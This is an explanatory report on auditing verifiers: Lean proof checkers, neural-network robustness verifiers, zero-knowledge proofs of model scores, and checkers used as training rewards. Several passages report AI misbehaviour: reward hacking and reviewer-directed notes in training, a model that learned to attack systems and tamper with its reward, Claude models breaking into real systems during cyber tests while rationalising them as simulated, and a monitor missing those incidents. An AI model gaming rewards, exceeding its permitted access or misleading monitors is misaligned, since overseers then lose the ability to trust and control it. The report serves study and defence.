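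*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's checks, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran with the AI tool Claude Code. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had tampered with the definition of the zeta function. The theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Con-leche's own comparison tool confirmed that the theorem was the one stated in Mathlib.

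Several checkers then went through the proof itself:

| Checker | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
| --- | --- |
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted every module |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, latest version, on the export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised the limit on the number of steps |
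| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Declined to give a verdict |
| Official kernel, on the export | Still running |
| comparator, from start to finish | Still running |

The two checkers that declined had encountered a kind of inductive type they didn't support, and they reported this instead of accepting or rejecting the proof. A checker that can report an inconclusive result is safer than one that can only accept or reject. The AI vulnerability scanners described earlier, for example, reported a clean result when they couldn't run a test.

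By the joint statement the next day, the official kernel, con-ron and several checkers written by other people in various programming languages had also accepted the export. Dozens of people had compiled the code themselves and obtained the same export file. Sutherland published the files, their fingerprints and the commands, so that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory could repeat the checks.

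Some of these steps would have been routine before the summer, but its bugs gave each one a specific purpose. The checks on the export exclude interference by a metaprogram, which is how four of the six bugs in the August list worked. The list of axioms excludes the `native_decide` trick, which was possible in principle because Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the faulty string function.

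Proofs like the Collatz one survive export, so only the kernels can catch them. Version 4.33.1 already contained the fixes from July and early August, and nanoda and con-leche don't share the official kernel's code. Lean4lean's agreement is weaker evidence, at least on inductive types. Unlike the others, con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. This also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be at fault. Ordinary checkers couldn't settle that, however many agreed, because they would all apply the same faulty rule.

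Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake in the proof through. De Moura also notes that the compiler and runtime used to build con-leche might contain bugs. Con-ron is a Rust version of the same checker, and Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to contain the same bugs.

The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes when unpacked, the kind of burden Paulson had complained about. But the export also let people who had no part in writing the proof check every step with programs of their own choosing. The Collatz proof needed two bugs, one of which was already fixed. To fool all of these programs, a false proof would have had to exploit bugs in nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and the official kernel, in versions that their developers had spent the summer trying to break.

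## Certificates about AI models: neural-network verifiers and cryptographic proofs

Outsiders could recheck the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it existed as a file. Most neural-network verifiers produce no proof file when they report that a property holds, so a user who doubts the result can only run another verifier on the whole problem.

### What a "holds" covers

The property is usually *robustness*. Someone picks an image x₀, its correct label, and a limit ε on how much each pixel may change. The verifier then has to establish that the network gives the correct label for every image within that limit:

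> for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε: margin(x) > 0

The margin is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The certificate covers one network and small changes to one image, so it does not guarantee anything about other images, larger changes, or other kinds of change, such as rotation.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to certify. One of these networks correctly classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small colour photographs. With ε at 2/255 of the brightness scale, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, certified 66.0% of the photographs and timed out on 6.6%, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph.

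The verified property can differ greatly from the one people care about. In one competition benchmark, about chatbots that should admit they are not human, the verified network is a small classifier with 128 hidden units. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box of such lists. The box is just big enough to hold some automatically generated rewordings of one sentence. The certificate doesn't cover the language model, the chatbot, or rewordings outside the box.

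### Following a range through the layers

No one can test every image within the limit, so a verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, which may be anything from 1 to 3, and computes:

> a = ReLU(2x − 1)
>
> b = ReLU(x − 2)
>
> margin = a − 2b

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Here 2x − 1 lies between 1 and 5, and so does a. Since x − 2 lies between −1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 2 · 1 = −1, which isn't enough to certify the network.

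In fact the margin never drops below 1. The estimate is too low because it combines the smallest a, which needs x = 1, with the largest b, which needs x = 3. Verifiers have two main ways to do better:

| Method | Calculation | Lowest possible margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ranges | a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 1 | −1 |
| Linear bounds | b ≤ (x − 1)/2, so the margin is at least (2x − 1) − (x − 1) = x | 1 |
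| Splitting the range | From 1 to 2, a ≥ 1 and b = 0; from 2 to 3, a ≥ 3 and b ≤ 1 | 1 in both halves |

Linear bounds track how each value depends on the input. The line (x − 1)/2 joins the values of b at the two ends of the range, and b never rises above it. The best tools in the recent competitions combine linear bounds with repeated splitting. A real network may need a vast number of splits, which is why verifiers often run out of time.

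If the last formula is instead a − 6b, the margin at x = 3 is 5 − 6 = −1, so the property is false. But a verifier that dropped the second half of the range because of a programming error would check only x from 1 to 2, find a margin of at least 1, and return "holds".

### When nobody finds a counterexample

The obvious way to test a "holds" result is to search for a counterexample, and most verifiers do this before they start the slow calculation. A failed search doesn't show whether no counterexample exists or the search missed one. In the tiny network, any x from 2.75 upwards is a counterexample, so a few random guesses would find one. But an image has many pixels, and its counterexamples may occupy a very small part of the permitted range, where a search can miss them.

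The 2023 competition included a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers built much like the networks behind language models. No participant found a counterexample to any instance, and the verifier Marabou returned "holds" for all of them. *SoundnessBench* reports that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

A similar result appeared in 2026. The tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, did so for 123. Again nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full credit. Its answers may all be correct, but on a benchmark of ordinary image networks ACT certified only 35 instances and α,β-CROWN certified 127, so ACT's perfect score on transformers is surprising enough to need a separate check.

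### SoundnessBench

SoundnessBench plants its counterexamples by training 26 small networks with two conflicting goals. Each network must give wrong answers at the planted points and right answers wherever a standard attack searches. The benchmark keeps a planted counterexample only if strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, fail to find it. This leaves 206 instances with hidden counterexamples. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary instances, so that a verifier can't pass by never answering "holds".

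In the two networks examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 away from points that the network classified correctly. The permitted change was 0.2 or 0.5, so a search could easily miss the planted points.

The developers then ran four verifiers, one of them in two versions. Every "holds" on the 206 instances was false:

| Verifier | False "holds" | Where | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
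| α,β-CROWN | 10 | Networks with average pooling | A wrong assumption in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | Networks with average pooling | The same library |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Vision transformers and one other network | Unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | | |
| PyRAT | 0 | | |

(α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have two ways of splitting the problem. The table gives the worse result. The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT couldn't process the transformers at all.)

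An average-pooling layer moves a small window across the image and replaces each patch with its average. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so that the patches lay side by side. When the window moved by a different distance, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used the library, comparing one with the other could have made the false answers look more reliable. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's developers again suspected the link to an external solver but hadn't confirmed it.

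The faulty verifiers also appeared to perform best, so a competition without planted counterexamples would have rewarded their bugs. On the ordinary instances with average pooling, α,β-CROWN answered "holds" for up to 75% and PyRAT for none. On the ordinary transformer instances, Marabou answered "holds" for all and α,β-CROWN for none.

SoundnessBench could miss small mistakes in the ranges a verifier uses. In another experiment, the developers deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use ranges that were too narrow. They had to cut the ranges by 26% to 50%, depending on the network, before the first false "holds" appeared. With smaller cuts, the verifiers were still unsound but never certified an instance with a planted counterexample.

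### Opposite answers that both earned points

The organisers of the 2025 competition included 50 SoundnessBench instances, all with counterexamples according to the people who proposed them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, scored the three tools that solved any of these instances in two ways:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Answered "holds" | Score with zero tolerance | Score with small tolerance |
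| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 84 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 36 | 0 |

Rounding differs between machines, so a counterexample that only just broke the property on a participant's computer could narrowly fail on the organisers'. Such a counterexample counted against tools that had answered "holds" if the tolerance was one millionth, but not if it was zero. The official ranking used zero tolerance, so NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for 30 answers that the benchmark's construction shows to be false. α,β-CROWN also earned points for giving the opposite answer to the same questions.

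α,β-CROWN's perfect score deserves some caution too. Huan Zhang, who co-leads its team, is also one of SoundnessBench's developers, so the team had every reason to expect hidden counterexamples and search harder. To their credit, the benchmark had exposed a bug in their own tool.

The choice of tolerance mattered well beyond SoundnessBench. Across the main part of the competition, 433 "holds" answers changed from correct to incorrect when the organisers allowed one millionth, 382 of them from a single tool, SobolBox. On a benchmark with 200 images, the tool NNV answered "holds" 190 times while α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. NNV came first with zero tolerance and scored nothing with the small one. (Its developers had added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. If NNV used it here, its "holds" was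 never meant as a proof.)

Neither setting is entirely right. A tolerance slightly changes the question, which can turn a true property into a false one. Outside SoundnessBench and a few similar benchmarks, nobody knows which of the 433 answers were actually wrong.

In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 now earns full points but can't prove another tool wrong, so two tools can still both earn points for opposite answers in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and say that any definition of a valid counterexample in such cases depends on the software that runs the network.

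SoundnessBench returned that year with 60 instances. Five tools each certified 14 of them, so this version apparently includes true properties as well. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one. The published table doesn't show how many of these were false passes, because the competition also penalises a "violated" verdict without a valid counterexample. The same ambiguity affects each tool's overall count of incorrect results, which is 955 for one early prototype. Vibecheck, which its developers call "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote the program from instructions, came second overall with no recorded errors.

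In the longer term, the organisers want to require a proof with every "holds" answer so that another program can recheck it, as Lean's external checkers do. Some verifiers can already produce such proofs, but according to *SoundnessBench*, the method is specific to one verifier and can't test most of the others.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Rounding causes a deeper problem than scoring disputes. Computers often run neural networks in *single precision*, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, it can represent only every eighth whole number. The order of a calculation then affects the result:

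> (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
>
> (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives 1 both times.

A neural network adds long lists of numbers. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software and the number of inputs processed at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. Verifiers, however, prove statements about an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the ideal network's exact result.

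Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this is not enough. They prove that a range calculated with one order of addition always contains the exact sum, but may exclude a sum that a computer gets with another order. Verifying with perfect precision wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still round.

To test this in practice, they built networks for recognising handwritten digits whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another showed the same difference in accuracy without any change of processor or software, depending on whether it received images one at a time or ten at a time.

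The researchers gave their networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten certified images on a network that misbehaves when run at a different precision from the verifier's. All ten also failed on a network that misbehaves only when numbers are added in certain rare orders, although none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered this misbehaviour. All ten detected the misbehaviour of an easier network.

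The designer of these sabotaged networks had to know something about where they would run. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so a certificate with a comfortable margin is probably still valid. The result matters most when a network's developer has a reason to deceive the person certifying it. This kind of hidden behaviour can occur on ordinary inputs, and testing in the wrong environment won't reveal it.

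Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem, but they point out that bounds are reliable if the deployed network always adds numbers in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. The certificate would then apply to that particular installation, and a software update could invalidate it.

### Proving a score while hiding the model

A neural-network verifier needs the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many AI companies keep these secret, so outsiders can't confirm that a published benchmark score came from the model the company names. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes cryptographic proofs that would let outsiders confirm this without seeing the weights.

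The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, like the ones Zcash stores for its notes. Software translates the network's calculation into a circuit, and the weights become part of the secret witness. The company then runs the model on a public set of test questions and proves that each output came from the committed weights. If 870 of 1,000 proved outputs match the correct answers, anyone can confirm the 87% score without seeing the weights. The method also works for measures of fairness.

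Proofs of accuracy existed before South and colleagues' work. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists papers that proved the predictions and accuracy of decision trees and of convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. South and colleagues built a system for standard neural networks in general and tried it on a sample of real-world models.

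By late 2025 researchers were adapting the idea for regulators. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a framework that organises the steps of such proofs into repeatable audits, with financial risk as its example. Its developers had measured its performance on models of increasing size, but industry case studies and audits of model robustness or dataset fairness were still to come.

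The computation these proofs require remains a concern, and part of it comes from constraints that protect soundness. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so a circuit must distinguish negative numbers from positive ones. Modulo 7, −3 and 4 are the same, so the circuit needs a rule such as "1 to 3 are positive, 4 to 6 are negative" and constraints that make the prover follow it. Without those constraints, a dishonest prover could treat −3 as a positive 4 and pass on 4 where the network would produce 0.

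*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) found that checks on intermediate values, such as range checks, sign checks and limits on remainders, make up as much as 48.7% of the constraints. Some are redundant, and removing them reduces the computation that proofs require, but the circuit becomes under-constrained if a necessary check is removed.

### What a proved score leaves open

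Even a flawless proof shows only that a company reported its model's score correctly, not that the test measures anything useful. Because the questions are public, the company could train its model on them and then prove an excellent but misleading score.

The proof also doesn't show which model customers use. A company could commit to its most careful model, prove the score, and serve a cheaper one. To rule this out, it would have to prove that every answer it gives customers came from the committed model, which would take far more computation than proving a single evaluation. A model that refuses dangerous requests during the test may also respond differently when the company adds other instructions or connects it to other software.

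The circuit may also differ from the network. Finite fields contain no fractions, so the software has to convert the weights to scaled whole numbers, and the proof covers the score of a rounded copy of the model. Running the copy and the original on the same inputs would reveal a large discrepancy or a wrongly translated layer, but not a missing constraint, because the prover in this test is honest and wouldn't exploit one.

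### Documented failures and inferred ones

False passes by neural-network verifiers are well documented. Examples include Marabou's results in 2023, the bugs SoundnessBench exposed in three verifiers, and the 30 false answers on SoundnessBench instances in 2025. All of these happened on benchmarks, and Szász and colleagues built their networks to produce false passes. No one in these cases deployed a network because of a false certificate and suffered harm.

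None of the real failures described so far involved a cryptographic proof about an AI model. The forged and forgeable proofs all concerned payments, general-purpose software or toolchains, so the risk to certificates about models is an inference from those cases. The inference is fairly strong for missing constraints. For example, circuits for neural networks need limits on remainders, and Veridise's auditors found such a limit missing from RISC Zero's division circuit. One faulty component for a common type of layer could affect every model that uses that component.

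A dishonest company might not bother to forge a score, because it could train on the public questions instead, which takes no cryptographic skill and produces a valid proof. If a company did forge a score, though, outsiders couldn't easily find out, since rerunning the test requires the weights.

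## Proof checkers and test suites as gates for AI output

Developers also use checkers on AI output. A Lean proof goes into a library if the kernel accepts it, and a program goes into use if it passes its tests. Benchmark scores also come from such pass-or-fail results. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The grader can simply compare the model's answer with the flag, but a match doesn't show how the model got it. In training, a pass earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did to pass.

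### A false pass as a reward

When a checker wrongly accepts a program, one faulty program gets through. If this happens during training, that program also becomes an example for the model to learn from.

Wilf and colleagues' training method shows how a verifier's error would spread. A proposer model writes specifications, and a solver model tries to write programs that meet them and trains on those that pass. Each problem is also labeled easy, medium, hard or impossible based on the share of attempts that pass, and the proposer uses these labels to write new problems of a chosen difficulty. A false pass would therefore enter the training data and make a problem look easier than it is. With a sound verifier, a small model trained this way solved 36.8% of the problems on one benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 3.8% for a model trained without the newly written problems.

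Suppose the verifier has a flaw. One attempt in 100 exploits it and passes, while one in ten of the honest attempts is correct and passes. About 9% of all passes are then false, which might be tolerable if people only used the verifier to accept programs. But if the next version of the model is trained to imitate the passing attempts, exploits make up 9% of its attempts and 50% of its passes. After another round, 91% of the passes are false. These figures assume that honest attempts don't improve. In practice they should, which would slow the rise in false passes. If a task is impossible to solve honestly, every pass is false from the first round.

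Companies do train on faulty tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments (tasks and their graders) for about a month in April 2026. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and *reward hacking* (earning a reward without doing the task). Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training for its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it kept earning a reward for honesty by adding one disclaimer after another.

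In Anthropic's checks on the environments, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model would then attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved as much. The misbehaviour had spread well beyond the training tasks. Because the experiment concentrated hackable environments, it doesn't show how much harm a few of them do among many good ones. Anthropic also doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misaligned behaviour.

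### Tests and specifications

Wilf and colleagues compare tests with formal verification using a function that sorts a list. Three tests give it the lists [1, 2, 3], [] and [3, 2, 2, 1] and compare the outputs with the right answers. A formal specification can require a sorted output for every input, and the verifier accepts only programs that meet this requirement.

But "the output is sorted" is an incomplete description of sorting, because an empty list is also sorted. A full specification must add that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The table compares three programs:

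| Program | Three tests | Specification: output is sorted | Specification: output is sorted and has the same numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorts every list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sorts lists of up to four numbers and leaves longer ones unchanged | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Always returns an empty list | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The verifier is correct in every row. The program that returns an empty list does meet the weak specification, and the tests catch it only because whoever wrote the expected answers knew what sorting means.

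A weak specification does little damage in the training loop. The researchers automatically filter out proposals that aren't valid specifications, but nobody has a particular program in mind, so any program that meets a valid specification is correct, even if the specification is odd. A weak specification becomes a problem when someone wants a particular result, such as a sorted list, and relies on a pass as evidence that the program produces it.

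### Misformalisation

A proof can also be correct but establish a statement that nobody intended. This error, called *misformalisation*, happens when someone translates an idea into formal language. For example, SP1's theorems about loading memory had the wrong widths, although their proofs were also unfinished.

A small slip can be enough. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes this instead:

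> For every even n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n.

The statement should say "p and q are both prime, and p + q = n". As written, it can be proved trivially by choosing p = q = 4. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition after "if" is false and there is nothing left to show. Lean would rightly accept this proof, and so would Comparator if the slip was in the challenge file.

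AI can make such slips more likely to survive. If a model translates a conjecture in several ways and keeps only the versions it can prove, it discards translations that are accidentally false but not those that are accidentally too weak. Rewarding the model for every accepted proof would also favor weak translations.

Only a person who knows the subject can confirm that a formal statement has the intended meaning. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives an example from the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026. One Lean file states that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. The kernel can confirm that the statement follows from Lean's definitions, but someone has to read those definitions to know that they describe the zeta function number theorists study. OpenAI's catalogue listed the review status of its formal statements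 as unchecked.

### A bet on expert scrutiny

In September 2026 a formal-methods researcher and a Lean metaprogrammer who works on Mathlib bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof would get past both Lean and the people who know it best. The researcher wins if someone publishes such a proof within a year and it meets these conditions:

- It passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Lean's forum.
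- At least 48 hours go by before anyone discovers the flaw, which may be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

The researcher expects AI companies to train heavily on Lean, because a proof checker gives a clear reward and investors want more capable models. In his experience, this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason Lean would be an exception. He speculates that this may already have happened, since it is unclear whether OpenAI's models were deliberately searching for all the Lean bugs the company reported or found some of them while optimizing for a reward. His work in computer security has also taught him that nobody can rule out a clever attack, and he expects models to improve faster than quick expert reviews do.

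The metaprogrammer agrees with much of this. He expects more bugs in Lean and believes that some capable model will cheat, but he is counting on experts to catch the cheating once they become suspicious. Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel will probably look wrong in at least one of the others. His example is the faulty definition behind the Collatz "disproof", which Lean's front end would have rejected. Experts can also study an exported proof without running its author's code. He adds that cheating usually requires odd code that stands out, and that Lean's community collectively understands nearly all of the system.

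He is less sure about very large proofs, where a small trick is easier to hide, and nobody could have read all of the Riemann hypothesis proof that appeared two months later. He also admits that he has thought less about wrong statements in the trusted challenge file. His inspection methods are good at finding malformed proofs, but a misformalised theorem can have an ordinary proof.

The bet also can't measure the worst outcome, because the metaprogrammer would win if a false proof fooled everyone for good. Despite their disagreement, both sides ask AI companies to consider what a model might learn from a bug in Lean during training, and want mathematicians to treat new definitions as warily as new axioms.

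### A safety proof and the system it describes

Some researchers hope to prove that a whole AI system is safe, not just check its work. Kang and Kim explain why tests can't replace such a proof. A program is safe if no input ever leads to a violation, however long the program runs. A single violation shows that a program is unsafe, but passing tests proves it safe only if the tests cover every case.

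Under modest assumptions, Kang and Kim prove that any automatic search that must eventually stop will find no violations in infinitely many unsafe programs. A more capable AI tester would find more violations but would still have this limit.

A proof can cover every run of a program with an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For example, a program that starts with the number 0 and at each step either adds 2 or multiplies by 3 can never reach 7. The number starts even and both steps keep it even, but 7 is odd.

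However, this proof is about an idealised program. On a real computer, another program might overwrite the stored number with 7. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer describe the machine. Similarly, a proof that an AI system can't leave its test environment depends on a list of the channels through which the system could act. If the real environment has a channel that isn't on the list, the proof doesn't cover that channel.

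Kang and Kim conclude that a safety proof moves the risk to four places. The verifier may be unsound, as Lean's kernel was in 2026. The underlying logical theory may be inconsistent, and no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The specification may fail to express what people mean by "safe". Finally, the deployed system may be able to do something that the model of it can't. This last problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where there is no deployed system.

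Kang and Kim don't see this as a reason to give up on proofs. Without a proof, each new system comes with a new claim of safety that only tests support. A proof replaces that claim with risk in known places, much of it common to many proofs. For example, logicians have studied the consistency of the standard theories for a century, and one verifier can serve thousands of projects. They say that this replacement is all that verification offers, and "that is a great deal".

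The reply is convincing for the verifier and the logical theory. Kang and Kim also count specifications as shareable, which is more optimistic because many systems need a new one. As they acknowledge, the match between model and reality needs checking on every deployed system, where an adversary will look for differences.

### Cybersecurity tests with an open connection

Anthropic assumed that the environment for its own tests matched the description given to the model. Before releasing a model, the company measures how well the model can break into computers, using capture-the-flag exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off. These tests are safe only if the practice machines are cut off from the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world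 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the exercises, knew this.

Anthropic discovered the problem in July 2026, when a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

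An open environment produces the same records as a sealed one as long as the model stays inside the exercise. Similarly, honest runs of an under-constrained circuit look the same as those of a correctly constrained one. Someone had to test the connection itself, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They also call for instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of statements that the model has no access, because those statements can be false.

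The review also missed a set of runs with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those runs, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

In September Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. After a closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from its statements alone. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, had the same weakness. They missed the most worrying of the incidents because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Separate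 monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

### Election answers and the safeguards behind them

In the other case, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI services answered ordinary questions about voting before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. She judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude did worst, with one in three answers wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

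NPR reported in November that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible because several of its safeguards are part of the Claude.ai website, not the model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a banner that directs people with voting questions to a nonpartisan information service, and instructions on political neutrality that the website adds to every conversation. Claude can also look up current information, but only when web search is on. A test through the developer interface may therefore measure a different system from the one most voters use. It can still be a fair test of applications that other companies build on Claude without adding these safeguards.

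If the nonprofit is right about the web interface, though, inactive safeguards can't explain most of the errors. Anthropic's published tests don't rule this out. They found that two of its models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time when asked about the midterms, but a model can search and still give the wrong deadline. A heading in Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) states that the company's safeguards "pointed people to reliable sources", but a banner can do that while the answer next to it is wrong. Separate error rates for the two interfaces, with a record of which safeguards were active for each answer, would help considerably to settle the dispute.

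An earlier election test also found a gap between an announced safeguard and the answers testers received. OpenAI had pledged to direct people with voting questions to the website CanIVote.org, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* found that none of the answers it collected from the company's model GPT-4 mentioned the site.

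## How to audit a verifier

The dispute over the election answers would be easier to settle if the testers had recorded which safeguards were active. An audit of a verifier starts with a similar record, in which the auditor writes down exactly what a "pass" is meant to establish and then lists the trusted computing base.

### Writing down the claim

A good example is the *trust manifest* in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026). In this large experiment, AI agents wrote formally verified checkers for the answers of several automated solvers, and no person read the code or the proofs. Each program has a manifest that lists its unproved assumptions, the code that reads input files, the code that prints verdicts, and any tool whose output nobody checks, with a reason for every entry. A separate program searches the code for unproved assumptions and reports an error if they don't match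 the manifest.

The agents wrote about 130,000 lines of proofs and checker code, but a person still had to review about 5,000 lines of specifications. Users also rely on up to 8,500 more lines of code that nobody has proved correct, most of which reads inputs and prints results.

Making the list draws attention to components that nobody has examined. Users of lean-zip, for example, relied on Lean's runtime, which no theorem covered. But a listed component can still be faulty.

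Gunton recommends recording the exact versions of the software and the official specification it should match, and rebuilding the proofs whenever the software changes. He also prefers a few theorems about the whole system to many small ones, because readers struggle to see what the small ones prove together.

### Checking that the hypotheses can all be true

For a machine-checked proof, the next step is to list each theorem's hypotheses and axioms and check whether they can all be true at once. If they can't, the theorem covers no cases, as with the SLTI theorem for SP1. Finding one case that meets every hypothesis rules this out. For example, "n is even" and "n is greater than 3" are compatible because 4 meets both.

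Compatible hypotheses can still exclude cases that matter, as those of the JALR theorem excluded the inputs that SP1 handled wrongly. The auditor therefore also has to check where each hypothesis comes from. Gunton did this for SP1. The theorem for one kind of addition assumes something that already follows from its other assumptions, which is harmless. The theorems about memory assume that memory fills the whole range of addresses, which is true of SP1, although the constraints don't establish it. The theorems for storing two, four or eight bytes assume that the address is a multiple of that number, which, according to a comment in the code, "should eventually come from" elsewhere. The JALR hypothesis had a similar comment, so searching for such comments is a quick way to find unfinished work.

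Philipp's appendix discloses a weakness of this kind. One of its theorems, about translating programs into questions for a solver, would apply to nothing if its background assumptions contradicted each other.

### Submitting false certificates

The auditor also submits certificates known to be false and confirms that the verifier rejects them, much as SoundnessBench does for neural-network verifiers.

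Suppose an auditor plants 150 errors and the verifier rejects them all. A verifier that misses 2% of such errors would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 2%. When a verifier rejects every planted error, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3 divided by the number planted, so getting the limit below 0.1% takes about 3,000 errors.

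Testing a verifier with planted errors only works if those errors are a fair sample of their kind, and it doesn't show whether the verifier catches other kinds. A verifier might reject a million proofs with a wrong final step and still accept one that exploits an unchecked parameter.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs checkers for Lean proofs on a shared set of tests. Joachim Breitner opened it in January 2026. The tests are exported proofs, which are plain data, so the Arena doesn't cover metaprograms or altered theorem statements. In late November it had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases with no expected answer.

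The corner cases exist because nobody has written a full specification for Lean checkers. In the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) asked whether a checker should copy every quirk of the official kernel. When the arena launched, for example, nanoda accepted definitions labelled as theorems. Nobody could use this to prove False, but nanoda's author added the missing check.

A checker can also decline a test, and the Arena treats crashes and timeouts as declining. The ranking depends first on how many invalid proofs a checker accepts, then on how many valid ones it rejects, and then on its speed on Mathlib. These are some of the 36 checkers:

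| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | 97 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| nanoda | 97 | 0 | 148 | 0 |
| con-leche | 94 | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| lean4lean | 97 | 0 | 143 | 7 |
| vow-lean-kernel | 84 | 2 | 116 | 1 |
| nanoclo-fortran | 91 | 6 | 148 | 0 |

(The checkers declined the remaining tests.)

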